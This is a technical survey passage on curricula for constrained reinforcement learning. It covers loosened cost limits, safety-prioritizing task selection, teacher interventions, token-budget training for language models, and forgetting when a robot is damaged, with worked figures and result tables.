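A teacher who controls the order of tasks can keep each change small. One way is to change only the cost limit, starting with a loose one and lowering it in steps to the limit the final policy must meet. In most published tests, this produced better policies than training at the final limit throughout. However, the agent can also learn an unsafe route under the loose limit and fail to abandon it when the limit tightens.

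### Separate limits for training and deployment

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must respect a cost limit once deployed but not while they train. They give the example of rescue workers who can survive only three minutes in freezing water but practise in warmer water, where they can stay for fifteen. Formally, the agent trains for B episodes in one CMDP and is then deployed in another that differs only in its cost limit. The deployment limit d_deploy is at least as strict as the training limit d_train, which can be infinite in a simulator, where violations harm nobody.

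The agent could train at the deployment limit from the start, but Shperberg and colleagues argue that this restricts exploration and can trap it in a poor solution. In their method, a cost-limit curriculum, a teacher sets the limit for each episode, and an existing algorithm such as CPO or PPO-Lagrangian does the learning. If p is the fraction of training completed, their three fixed schedules all have the form

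$$d(p)=d_{\text{deploy}}+w(p)\,(d_{\text{train}}-d_{\text{deploy}}),$$

where the weight w falls from 1 to 0. It is 1 − p in the linear schedule, cos(πp/2) in the cosine schedule, and (e^{−p} − e^{−1})/(1 − e^{−1}) in the exponential one. The table shows what they do over 1,000 episodes when the limit falls from 100 to 25. The last column adds up how far the limit is above 25 in each episode.

| Schedule | Limit at episode 250 | Limit at episode 500 | Limit at episode 750 | Extra cost allowed in total |
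|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73.8 | 53.3 | 37.4 | about 31,300 |
| Linear | 81.3 | 62.5 | 43.8 | about 37,500 |
| Cosine | 94.3 | 78.0 | 53.7 | about 47,700 |

A gradual change also suits both families of algorithms better than a sudden one. In the previous section's example, the multiplier had to rise from 0 to 2, which takes a total of 200 units of cost above the limit whether the limit changes gradually or suddenly. Spreading the rise over 400 updates keeps the average excess at 0.5, and much of that excess occurs while the limit is still loose. For CPO, a linear schedule with 20 episodes per update lowers the limit by only 1.5 at a time, so an ordinary update can often meet the new limit without a recovery step.

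### How much cost a schedule allows

CPO's per-update bound limits the next policy's cost return to the current limit plus a slack term. Shperberg and colleagues add this bound up over all B episodes. The limits in a linear schedule average (d_train + d_deploy)/2, which gives

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}J_C(\pi_{b+1})\ \le\ \frac{B\,(d_{\text{train}}+d_{\text{deploy}})}{2}+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_{b+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

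The last sum is the total slack. With 1,000 episodes and a limit that falls from 100 to 25, the first term is 62,500. A constant limit of 25 would give 25,000, so the schedule allows an additional cost of 37,500.

Shperberg and colleagues suggest using the bound in reverse, to choose the training limit from a budget for all of training. If the agent may incur a total cost of 40,000 over 1,000 episodes, the first term allows a starting limit of 55. But that calculation leaves out the slack, which was about 140 per update in the earlier example. Over 1,000 episodes the slack adds 140,000, so no starting limit would fit the budget.

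This sum, which the paper calls the cumulative constraint violation, includes all cost, not just the cost above the limit. A policy with a cost return of 25 in every episode never exceeds a limit of 25 but adds 25,000 to the sum. The same argument can bound the excess alone. No policy exceeds the limit for its episode by more than the slack, so the violation regret relative to the deployment limit is at most 37,500 plus the slack. The curriculum gives up this part of the protection, which does no harm in a simulator.

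### One map where loosening helps and one where it hurts

RiverGrid is a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal tile, and each time step in a river tile has a cost of 1. On one map the agent has to cross at least five river tiles and the cost limit is five, so only the straight crossing reaches the goal within the limit. Shperberg and colleagues trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian directly at this limit, and both learned to stay at the starting position. An agent that still moves partly at random will seldom cross in exactly five steps, so its early attempts probably exceed the limit. The easiest way to reduce cost is then to stop entering the water. With any of the three schedules, both algorithms found the crossing.

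On the other map, the agent may enter at most one river tile, but a dry route leads around the water. With direct training, both algorithms found the dry route. With each of the three fixed schedules, both ended with a policy that broke the deployment limit. The agent probably learned to go through the water under the loose limit and rarely tried the dry route by the time the limit tightened, so it had little evidence that the dry route was good.

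The two results are consistent. On the first map, the best policy under a loose limit is also the best under the strict one, so early training moves the agent toward the policy it will eventually need. On the second, the two policies take different routes, and small policy updates do not easily lead from one to the other. In a large problem, the designer usually won't know in advance which case applies.

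### A teacher that waits for the learner

A fixed schedule lowers the limit whether or not the agent has learned anything. It also ignores the cost the agent actually incurs, so it may spend many episodes lowering the limit from 100 to 60 when the agent's cost is already 30. Shperberg and colleagues therefore propose a dynamic teacher, which compares the last W episodes with the W before them:

1. If average reward or average cost has changed by more than a set fraction (10% in the experiments), the agent is still learning, and the limit stays where it is.
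2. If both are stable and the average cost is within the current limit, the teacher lowers the limit to slightly below that average cost, but never below the deployment limit.
3. If both are stable but the cost is above the limit, the agent is stuck, and the teacher adds noise to its policy to make it explore.

With this teacher, both algorithms found the dry route on the second map.

The reduction in the second step is the gap between the average cost and the deployment limit, divided by the number of episodes left. With an average cost of 60, a deployment limit of 25 and 500 episodes left, the reduction is only 0.07, so the new limit is 59.93. The teacher can make this change only once every W episodes. If W is 20 and the agent's cost stays exactly at the limit, the limit is still about 54 when 20 episodes remain. Under the printed rule, most of the tightening therefore has to come from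 the agent's cost falling by itself, after which the teacher prevents it from rising again.

### Results on Safety Gym

Shperberg and colleagues tested the schedules on three Safety Gym tasks in which a car robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons, with the benchmark's higher density of hazards. They ran each combination with five seeds for 10 million steps, and the deployment limit applied for the last 500,000. The table shows how much the return improved over the same algorithm trained at the deployment limit throughout, as a range across the three tasks.

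| Schedule | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Added cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% | lowest |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% | second lowest |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% | highest of the fixed schedules |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% | similar to linear |

As expected, the fixed schedules rank in the same order by added cost as in the earlier table. But a looser limit did not always lead to a higher return. Among the fixed schedules, the cosine schedule earned the highest return on only one task, and the linear schedule did so on the other two. The dynamic teacher earned the highest return overall on all three tasks at about the same cost as the linear schedule, which suggests that when the limit is loose matters as well as how loose it is.

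The percentages are hard to interpret without the baselines. If direct training earned a return of only 0.3, a 900% rise adds 2.7, whereas an 80% rise from 10 adds 8. Small baselines also make percentages unstable. If other seeds could easily have given a baseline of 0.15 or 0.45 instead of 0.3, a final return of 3 would be a rise of anywhere from 570% to 1,900%.

PPO-Lagrangian's baseline return is often low. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, its average return would have had to rise by about 227% to match CPO's. The largest gains may therefore come from tasks where direct training left the car barely useful. Improving those runs is worthwhile, but other remedies for overcaution might also improve them. For example, Shperberg and colleagues did not test a PID multiplier, which Stooke and colleagues had found could combine high return with few violations.

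PPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the deployment limit with and without a curriculum. CPO's final policies exceeded it by similar amounts in both cases. The 15–80% reward gains from using a curriculum with CPO are therefore differences between infeasible policies. The curriculum raised CPO's reward without making the violations much worse, but these results don't show that it helps CPO find a good feasible policy.

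### Other ways to loosen a constraint

Shperberg and colleagues believed that theirs was the first curriculum of cost limits, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already loosened CPO's constraint early in training. Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, keeps the limit fixed and changes the estimated cost advantages. The main change adds an extra charge to actions that lead to unsafe states,

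$$\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha}\,V_C(s'),$$

where V_C(s′) is the predicted future cost from the next state s′. The factor β is 1 while an episode's cost so far is within the limit and falls towards 0 once it is over. The factor α starts near 1 and falls towards 0 during training.

The extra charge can loosen CPO's constraint rather than tighten it, because the constraint depends on the forecast change in cost. When an update makes the charged actions rarer, the forecast overstates how much cost it saves, which leaves room to pursue reward elsewhere. If V_C(s′) is 10 and β is 0.5, the extra charge is 45 at α = 0.9 but less than 0.6 at α = 0.1, so the loosening shrinks as α falls.

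On four simulated tasks, ESB-CPO's return was at least as high as the best constrained baseline's, and its cost ended at or very near the limit. The clearest example was a drone flying in a circle, where return and cost were both close to those of unconstrained TRPO early in training, and the cost then came down to the limit. On that task and one where a car pushes a box, ESB-CPO had a much higher return than CPO but also slightly higher costs, so the extra cost may account for some of the gain.

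*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) uses a loose limit only to collect better examples. It trains its initial policy under a higher cost limit. Many of the resulting episodes exceed the strict limit, but a considerable number combine high reward with acceptable cost, and these serve as good examples for later training.

The opposite schedule, which starts with a strict limit and relaxes it, makes sense when violations during training matter. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use it in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* because they had observed that a low limit reduces the burst of violations early in training. They used PPO with a PID multiplier, a primal-dual method, and raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 on Safety Gym. Compared with the same method at a constant limit, return was similar and cost was generally lower, both during training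 and at the end. The early burst became smaller but did not disappear. Learning was also slower, since the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies.

They also add the remaining budget to the agent's state, so that it can act more carefully after incurring a high cost early in an episode. On a pendulum task with a limit on average cost, this alone almost eliminated violations by PPO-Lagrangian and made the schedule unnecessary. A limit on expected cost does not require the extra information, because a policy that sees only the original state can achieve any return and cost that a policy with memory can. The information probably helps by making learning easier, since the agent can see a violation approaching instead of finding out after the episode.

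### Stages with fixed penalties

*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) tightens a constraint in stages, but uses a fixed penalty for violations instead of a learned multiplier or a trust-region method such as CPO. Three simulated agents must move to cover three landmarks without coming within 0.3 units of each other. The safety distance is absent in the first stage, 0.25 in the second and the full 0.3 in the third. With more stages, the permitted shortfall from the full distance would shrink to zero in equal steps.

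Ni and colleagues also use the unconstrained first stage to set the penalty. They measure how quickly the agents can finish the task, then calculate how large the penalty must be for a collision never to be worthwhile. The reward for covering the landmarks is 10, and the penalty for a collision is 12.5. A penalty ten times smaller led to more collisions. One ten times larger prevented them, but the agents more often failed to cover the landmarks, perhaps because they became too cautious.

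By the last stage, the method outperformed an established reward design on collisions, completion and time across three seeds. But the two also differ in their rewards and in when an episode ends, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stages.

### Token budgets for language models

Each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes while reasoning takes time and money. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems under a token budget that tightens. They used neither a primal-dual nor a trust-region method. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and within the budget, and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary policy gradient method maximises the average reward. This is stricter than a limit on expected cost, because a short answer cannot compensate for one that exceeds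 the budget. It also makes it difficult to train at the target budget from the start, because if the model almost never answers correctly within that budget, almost every reward is 0 and the model has little to learn from.

The teacher sets a separate budget for each question. It picks the smallest budget, no lower than the target, at which at least half of the model's last ten answers to the question (15 in one experiment) would have earned the reward. Suppose eight of the ten answers are correct, with lengths of 40, 55, 60, 70, 90, 100, 120 and 130 tokens. The budget is then 90, because five correct answers fit within it. As the model learns to give shorter answers, the budget falls. If fewer than half the answers are correct, regardless of length, the budget rises to include all the correct ones. The teacher can score old answers against any budget, so the model doesn't need to generate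 extra ones.

Tzannetos and colleagues analyse this idea on a binary tree of depth H, where only the leftmost of the 2^H leaves is within the target budget. An agent that turns at random needs 2^H episodes on average to find that leaf once. The curriculum starts with a budget that allows the left half of the leaves, so half the episodes earn a reward and the agent can learn the first turn. The next budget allows the left quarter, and so on. The number of episodes needed then grows as H³. With a 5% failure probability at each stage, their formula gives about 2,750 episodes at depth 12 and 12,400 at depth 20, compared with 4,096 and about a million for direct training.

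The comparison overstates the difference, because the cubic result allows a wrong turn with probability 2/(H+1) at every level. At either depth, the agent's guaranteed chance of reaching the correct leaf is therefore only about 13.5%. A higher chance would require more episodes, but the number would still grow much more slowly with depth than 2^H.

The language-model experiments used two sets of school-level problems, SVAMP and the harder GSM8K, with three runs per setting. The target budget for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math was 10% of the original answer's length. For the 7-billion-parameter MetaMath, it was 20% on SVAMP and 35% on GSM8K. The table shows the share of test answers that were correct and within the target budget at the end of training.

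| Training method | Qwen, SVAMP | Qwen, GSM8K | MetaMath, SVAMP | MetaMath, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive budget for each question | 74% | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| One adaptive budget for all questions | 63% | 48% | 62% | 46% |
| Penalty on length, no budget | 69% | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| Exponential schedule | 55% | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| Target budget throughout | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct training failed completely in three of the four settings. The exponential schedule, which Tzannetos and colleagues credit to Shperberg and colleagues, did much better on SVAMP than on GSM8K. With Qwen on GSM8K, a single adaptive budget more than doubled the exponential schedule's score, so reacting to the model's progress helped even without separate budgets. The length penalty was a much stronger competitor, scoring 52% to the adaptive budget's 43% halfway through training in the same setting.

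On a laptop, the adaptive budget cut Qwen's average SVAMP answer from 138 tokens to 3 and its response time from 7.5 seconds to 0.6, while accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. But the same model reached 91% when trained without a token budget, so the short answers lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with training without a budget.

*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud et al., 2025) also avoids both families and uses a softer reward, which adds points for a correct answer, the right format and length. The length points are highest when the response exactly matches the budget, and fall steadily to zero at no tokens or at twice the budget. The model can therefore exceed the budget and still receive most of its reward, and it gets no extra length points for a response shorter than the budget. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses a similar length reward and a shrinking budget,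 and likewise instructs the model to use exactly the current number of tokens.

Hammoud and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, lowering the token budget exponentially from 256 to 87, and compared this schedule with a constant budget of 87. Accuracy on GSM8K was 86.2% with the schedule and 82.7% with the constant budget, with responses of almost the same length. Before this training, the model had reached 83.6% with about 258 tokens. On SVAMP, which was not in the training data, the schedule raised accuracy from 77.7% to 85.0%.

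They trained another model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The schedule raised accuracy from 38.8% to 43.4% and shortened the average response from 179 tokens to 137, still well over the final budget. They appear to have trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so both accuracy figures may overstate how well the models handle new ones. The gains are much smaller than those of Tzannetos and colleagues, probably because a constant budget does less harm with this reward. A correct answer that is too long still earns points, so the model can learn from it even when the budget is tight from the start.

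## Training on easier environments first

A teacher can also keep the cost limit fixed and make the environment easier, for example with nearer goals or fewer hazards. Most programs that automatically choose such tasks do so based only on reward. This can increase constraint violations, because an agent sometimes earns its highest return on tasks where it drives through hazards.

### Goals inside the hazards

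*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small environment called safety-maze. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal somewhere along the top. Hazards lie in between, but the agent can avoid them by following the bottom row and then the right-hand column. It loses 1 unit of reward per step until it arrives. Entering the hazards incurs a cost of 0.25, and the cost limit is zero.

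The teacher controls the goal's position and its tolerance, which is how close the agent must get to reach the goal. CURROT, a method Klink and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks without costs, starts with goals near the agent and moves them towards the top as the agent's return improves. The direct route crosses the hazards, so CURROT places most of its early goals inside them, close enough to the start to offer a high return. To reach these goals, the agent has to enter the hazards and violate the constraint. If it stays out, it fails the tasks it is supposed to learn from.

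When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier in a primal-dual method can never fall, so early violations are especially damaging. If an agent first trains on goals inside the hazards, the resulting penalty remains for the rest of training, even after the goals move to safe locations.

### Moving tasks towards the target

Koprulu and colleagues describe the teacher's choices with a *contextual CMDP*, a family of CMDPs that share their states, actions, discount factor and cost limit. A *context* x selects one member of the family by setting its transition probabilities, reward function, cost function and starting states. In the maze, x consists of the goal's two coordinates and its tolerance. The agent observes x, so a single policy can behave differently in each context. If φ is the distribution of target contexts, the problem is

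$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[J(\pi;x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[J_C(\pi;x)\big]\le d.$$

The teacher trains the agent on a sequence of other distributions ϱ that gradually approach φ. CURROT measures how far apart two distributions are with the *Wasserstein distance* W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every goal in one distribution lies 3 units west of its counterpart in the other, the distance is 3.

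Koprulu and colleagues' own method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), chooses the next distribution by solving

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\varrho}\ W_2(\varrho,\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad & J(\pi_k;x)\ge\zeta\ \text{ and }\ J_C(\pi_k;x)\le\tilde d\ \text{ wherever }\varrho(x)>0,\\ & W_2(\varrho,\varrho_+)\le\Delta.\end{aligned}$$

Here ϱ₊ is a distribution over contexts in which the agent has recently succeeded, and Δ limits how far the next tasks may move from those contexts. The teacher estimates the return and cost in each context from recent episodes. CURROT solves the same problem without the cost threshold d̃.

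An invented example with three possible goals shows the effect. The return threshold ζ is 0.6 and the cost threshold d̃ is 0.25.

| Goal | Distance to target | Current return | Current cost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the hazards | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| In the safe corridor | 6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| At the target | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The agent cannot yet reach the target often enough. Of the two remaining goals, CURROT selects the one inside the hazards because it is closer to the target. SCG rejects that goal because of its cost and selects the one in the corridor.

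SCG applies its cost threshold, d̃, to each context separately, whereas the agent's constraint applies to the average across contexts. The threshold is also looser than the agent's cost limit. In the maze, d̃ was 0.25, the cost of entering the hazards once, so the teacher could use contexts in which the agent still had to reduce its cost.

### Safety first, then reward

At the start of training, the agent may not meet the thresholds in any context. SCG therefore has three phases:

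1. **Safety.** SCG keeps a buffer of successful contexts. A new context joins the buffer if the agent's cost there is no higher than the buffer's median, and it replaces an older one. This tends to lower the median, and the phase ends when the median reaches d̃.
2. **Reward.** SCG applies the same procedure to reward, adding contexts where the return is at least the buffer's median, until the median reaches ζ.
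3. **Target tasks.** A context now counts as successful only if it meets both thresholds, and SCG moves the training distribution towards φ.

In the first two phases, SCG constructs ϱ₊ by centring a normal distribution on each successful context. During the safety phase, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\max\Big(\sigma_{\min},\ \frac{2\,(C-\tilde d)}{C_{\max}-\tilde d}\Big),$$

where C is the agent's cost in that context and C_max is the highest cost so far. If C_max is 4.25 in the maze, a context with a cost of 2.25 has a standard deviation of 1, and a context with a cost of 0.25 has the minimum, 0.001. SCG therefore searches widely around contexts that are still dangerous and stays close to safe ones. It also gives low-cost contexts more weight, and on some tasks it gradually shifts part of this weight to contexts with high reward.

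In the maze, SCG started with high-tolerance goals along the bottom row. It then moved the goals up the right-hand column and lowered their tolerance. Some early goals lay inside hazards or walls, but the agent could get close enough to them from outside.

### Results of Safe Curriculum Generation

Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the maze and on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In safety-goal and safety-passage a car had to reach a goal, and in safety-push the agent had to push a box to a goal. They used ten seeds and 2 million steps in the maze, and five seeds and 1.5 to 3 million steps on the other tasks. The learner was always PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero.

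The comparison included CURROT and four other curriculum methods that ignore cost and choose tasks by criteria such as intermediate difficulty or recent progress. Two more baselines were simple attempts to make CURROT safe. CURROT4Cost replaces the return threshold with a cost threshold, and NaiveSafeCURROT subtracts cost from reward. A final baseline trained on the target tasks from the start.

SCG's typical final policy had zero cost and the highest success rate on all four tasks. CURROT matched SCG's success rate only in the maze, where it reached 100% success and zero cost but had high violation regret. The two safer versions of CURROT had violation regret similar to or below SCG's in the maze, but their success rates varied between runs. In safety-goal, SCG's policies still failed for some goals just above the hazards.

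With a limit of zero, violation regret equals the total expected cost of training, because every unit of cost is a violation. Koprulu and colleagues calculate it over the contexts the agent trained on, so it includes the easy stages. On safety-goal and safety-push, SCG had much less regret than direct training, which was among the worst methods. SCG therefore reduced total violations on these tasks and did not just move them to an earlier stage.

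In the maze, direct training had the lowest regret, but it did not learn the task reliably, and an agent that never leaves its corner violates no constraints. Koprulu and colleagues also measured the regret each policy would have incurred on the target tasks at every stage of training. In the maze, SCG's regret on this measure was the last to level off, so moving the agent to the target tasks before the curriculum had finished would lose some of the benefit.

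Switching to a different constrained algorithm did not remove the need for a curriculum. When Koprulu and colleagues trained CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS directly on the target tasks in safety-push, all three had high violation regret, and they failed to find an optimal policy in several runs. The maps favour SCG, though, because Koprulu and colleagues designed them so that reward and safety conflict. If the direct route to the target were safe, a curriculum based only on reward might do just as well.

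An ablation on safety-push tested SCG without some of its phases. Starting directly in the third phase, which amounts to adding a cost threshold to CURROT, gave the highest regret, the slowest learning and a lower final success rate. Leaving out only the safety phase produced unsafe final policies in several runs. Leaving out only the reward phase slowed learning slightly but otherwise did little harm. The early search for safe contexts thus contributed more than the cost threshold itself.

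SCG was sensitive to its settings. Lowering the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 on safety-push could reduce regret, but results varied more between runs and several final policies had non-zero cost. Shifting the weight from safety to reward over 5 or 20 curriculum updates, instead of 10, lowered the success rate. SCG has no guarantee on total violations. If all the initial contexts are dangerous, it may take many updates to find safe ones.

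### A teacher that rescues the student

A teacher can also let the agent practise on the real task and stop it just before it does harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind, CISR, which gives the teacher a set of *interventions*. Each intervention consists of some trigger states and a rule for moving the agent to a safe state whenever it enters one of them. The teacher doesn't need to know how to perform the task, but someone has to supply the interventions.

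Turchetta and colleagues prove one result about safety during training and another about safety afterwards. During training, the student never reaches an unsafe state if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no single step can lead from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one, because the teacher can then always act in time.

The other result requires a limit on how often the teacher rescues the student. Suppose the final policy may reach an unsafe state in at most a fraction κ of episodes. During training, this limit is κᵢ, and the student may enter trigger states at most τᵢ times per episode in expectation. If τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ, every policy that is feasible with the teacher is also feasible without it. For example, a student that is rescued an average of 0.06 times per episode and still reaches an unsafe state in 2% of episodes will reach one in at most 8% of episodes without the teacher.

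The student is a primal-dual learner that combines PPO with multipliers for these limits. When the intervention changes, the student keeps its policy and critics but resets its optimiser, so that running averages from the previous stage cannot distort the first updates after the change.

Keeping one intervention throughout is safe but can hold the student back, so the teacher learns which interventions to use and when to switch. It trains a series of students from scratch and adjusts its switching rules based on each student's final performance, using Bayesian optimisation to find good rules in few trials.

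On a difficult version of Frozen Lake, soft resets moved the student back one step and hard resets returned it to the start. Students trained only with hard resets did not explore enough to reach the goal. Those trained only with soft resets stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would be final without the teacher. After 30 students, the teacher had learned to begin with soft resets and then switch to hard ones. This sequence led to better policies than any single intervention or training without a teacher. Training without a teacher also caused thousands of failures.

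In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it cannot sense. One intervention keeps the craft inside a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other keeps it inside a wide one. The learned sequence uses the narrow funnel first. The table shows averages over ten students.

| Training | Final return | Final failure rate | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
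| Learned sequence | 233.8 | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel only | 183.0 | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 210.6 | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No teacher | 236.3 | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The learned sequence avoided more than 99.8% of training failures with almost no loss of return. This count excludes failures by the students used to train the teacher. But if training the teacher took 30 students, as on Frozen Lake, and they averaged 3.4 failures each, that would add only about 100 failures, less than a tenth of the number for one student trained without a teacher.

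The higher final failure rate could matter more. If the difference of 2.6 percentage points is real, the extra failures after training would equal the number avoided during training after about 47,000 landings. But the difference may well be due to chance. When Turchetta and colleagues used the same sequence to train students with noisy sensors, the final failure rate was lower, at 10.5% compared with 11.8% without a teacher, and training failures fell from 1,652 to about 3.

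CISR's main limitation is that it needs a way to carry out the rescues. In Lunar Lander, the teacher sets the craft's velocity to zero and moves it to a safe position. That is easy in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody, but hard with a real spacecraft. Turchetta and colleagues cite stall prevention and collision avoidance in aircraft as examples of reliable interventions in practice.

### Difficulty levels set by hand

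In the simplest curriculum, a designer puts a few levels of difficulty in order. HASARD, a 2025 benchmark by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy based on the video game Doom, included a test of such a curriculum. Koprulu and colleagues cite it as showing the benefits of a handcrafted curriculum. Results on the later CRAX benchmark were mixed.

Tomilin and colleagues compared three ways of training for level 3, the hardest of CRAX's three levels, and gave each method 500 million steps. Direct training used all the steps on level 3. The curriculum used about 167 million steps on each level and carried the network parameters from one level to the next. The transfer method trained unconstrained PPO on level 3 for half the steps, then used its parameters to start a constrained algorithm for the other half.

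| Task | Change from level 1 to level 3 | Curriculum compared with direct training | Transfer compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Smaller goals, and 8 solid hazards added to 12 that the robot can pass through | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | Hazards rise from 4 to 10 | Better for every method except the PID multiplier | Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit |
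| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 m to 2 m | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height | Maximum height falls from 1.30 m to 1.00 m | Better | No improvement |

The results of training directly on level 3 show how much room there was to improve. Each entry gives the reward, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25.

| Task | Unconstrained PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | P3O | FOCOPS |
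|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.7 (192.7) | 7.0 (18.8) | 8.6 (26.0) | 56.0 (23.5) | 63.6 (26.6) |
| Reacher Reach | 206.2 (105.6) | 18.5 (23.1) | 42.7 (23.6) | 47.5 (20.8) | 125.4 (24.2) |
| Walker Pathway | 11,025 (36.7) | 2,076 (14.8) | 1,148 (10.4) | 2,098 (13.3) | 769 (6.3) |
| Humanoid Height | 3,868 (53.8) | 1,984 (6.2) | 2,658 (6.0) | 2,753 (5.4) | 376 (7.7) |

On Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, direct training kept the agent's cost well below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 8,974 on the first level of Walker Pathway but only 2,076 on the third, where its cost was also well below the limit. The agent probably had trouble learning to walk among so many hazards. A curriculum lets it learn to walk first, and on these two tasks the benefit outweighed having only a third as many training steps on the target level.

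A point robot hardly has to learn how to move, which may be why the curriculum did not help on Point Goal. The levels also differ in kind, because solid hazards appear only from level 2 onwards. The curriculum had plenty of room to improve on direct training, which reached a reward of only 7.0 with PPO-Lagrangian.

Part of the curriculum's advantage on level 3 may come from compensating for a poor PPO clip setting. The smaller clip that helped on the pushing task also raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest level of Reacher Reach from 38 to 109.

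Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training only when agents trained directly on level 1, so they did not test whether the curriculum reduced total violations. It probably did on Walker Pathway, where the constrained methods stayed within the cost limit on level 1 and even unconstrained PPO finished within it on level 2. The first two thirds of the curriculum were therefore probably almost free of violations, while direct training spent all its steps on level 3. On Humanoid Height, probably only the first third was this safe, because unconstrained PPO had a cost of 52 on level 2.

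Transfer almost certainly increases the total, because half of training has no constraint. If PPO's cost during that half equals its final cost in the table, this alone adds an excess of about 84 per episode on Point Goal and 6 on Walker Pathway, averaged over the whole training budget. Transfer helped only on Walker Pathway, where the unconstrained policy exceeded the limit least. A constrained algorithm has less behaviour to unlearn when that excess is small, though four tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

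### Practising where safety is uncertain

After ordinary training, a teacher can also concentrate on situations in which the policy may not be safe. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, identify these situations and then bound the probability that the trained policy breaks a safety rule. Their learner is plain PPO, with no cost limit or multiplier. The method has four steps:

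1. Train the policy for 100,000 episodes. At the same time, train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image.
2. Run the policy for 1,000 episodes and label each one safe or unsafe. From these labels, fit two *barrier certificates*, which are boundaries around the states from which the policy is likely to stay safe. One boundary is strict and the other lenient.
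3. Generate states that lie between the two boundaries, where the policy's safety is uncertain.
4. Train for another 100,000 episodes, using starting points from which earlier episodes reached such states.

Prashant and Easwaran then refit the boundaries and calculate new bounds on the probability of a violation. They compare their method with other ways of using the second 100,000 episodes, including adversarial training, which disturbs the agent's inputs to make the policy more robust. The table gives the lower and upper bounds, averaged over seeds.

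| Training | Four-legged ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Generated states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |
| More ordinary PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Adversarial curriculum | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |

More ordinary training raised the ant's average reward from 0.62 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the bounds on its violations did not improve. With generated states, the reward rose to 0.94 and the upper bound fell by more than half, to 0.18, which still allows a violation in almost one episode out of five. An adversarial curriculum did almost as well on both tasks, so much of the gain may come from practising difficult cases of any kind.

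The bounds also assume that the agent will face the same distribution of episodes in deployment as in the sample. Under that assumption, counting failures in 1,000 episodes would estimate the violation probability to within about 5 percentage points at a similar level of confidence, whereas the interval for the ant was 30 points wide after the first phase. The certificates are therefore an inefficient way to estimate overall risk, and are mainly useful for finding the states where the agent needs more practice.

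Prashant and Easwaran do not count violations during training. The second phase starts from points that previously led towards danger, so it may well cause more violations than ordinary training, at least at first. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical robot those violations could outweigh the benefit of a safer final policy.

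## Task changes the learner does not choose

When a robot loses a leg, no teacher controls the size or timing of the change. The most direct tests of constrained algorithms in this setting come from two papers by overlapping groups at Vanderbilt University. On average, CPO showed more forgetting than any other method tested, and its constraint cost jumped when the task changed. PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version showed about as much forgetting as unconstrained PPO on two benchmarks. On the third, they learned too little for the forgetting measurements to be very informative.

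### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, trained two simulated robots that suffer damage and repairs. HalfCheetah runs on two legs in a vertical plane, and Ant walks on four. Both earn reward for moving east, and both incur a cost of 1 for every step above a fixed speed, which is 3.21 metres per second for the cheetah and 2.62 for the ant. The condition of the robot changes every million steps:

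1. Intact
2. Back legs missing
3. Intact
4. Front legs missing
5. Back legs missing
6. Intact
7. Front legs missing
8. Intact

The cheetah loses one leg at a time and the ant loses two. The damage is drastic because a single policy could handle every version of the robot if the changes were milder, such as a different mass or friction.

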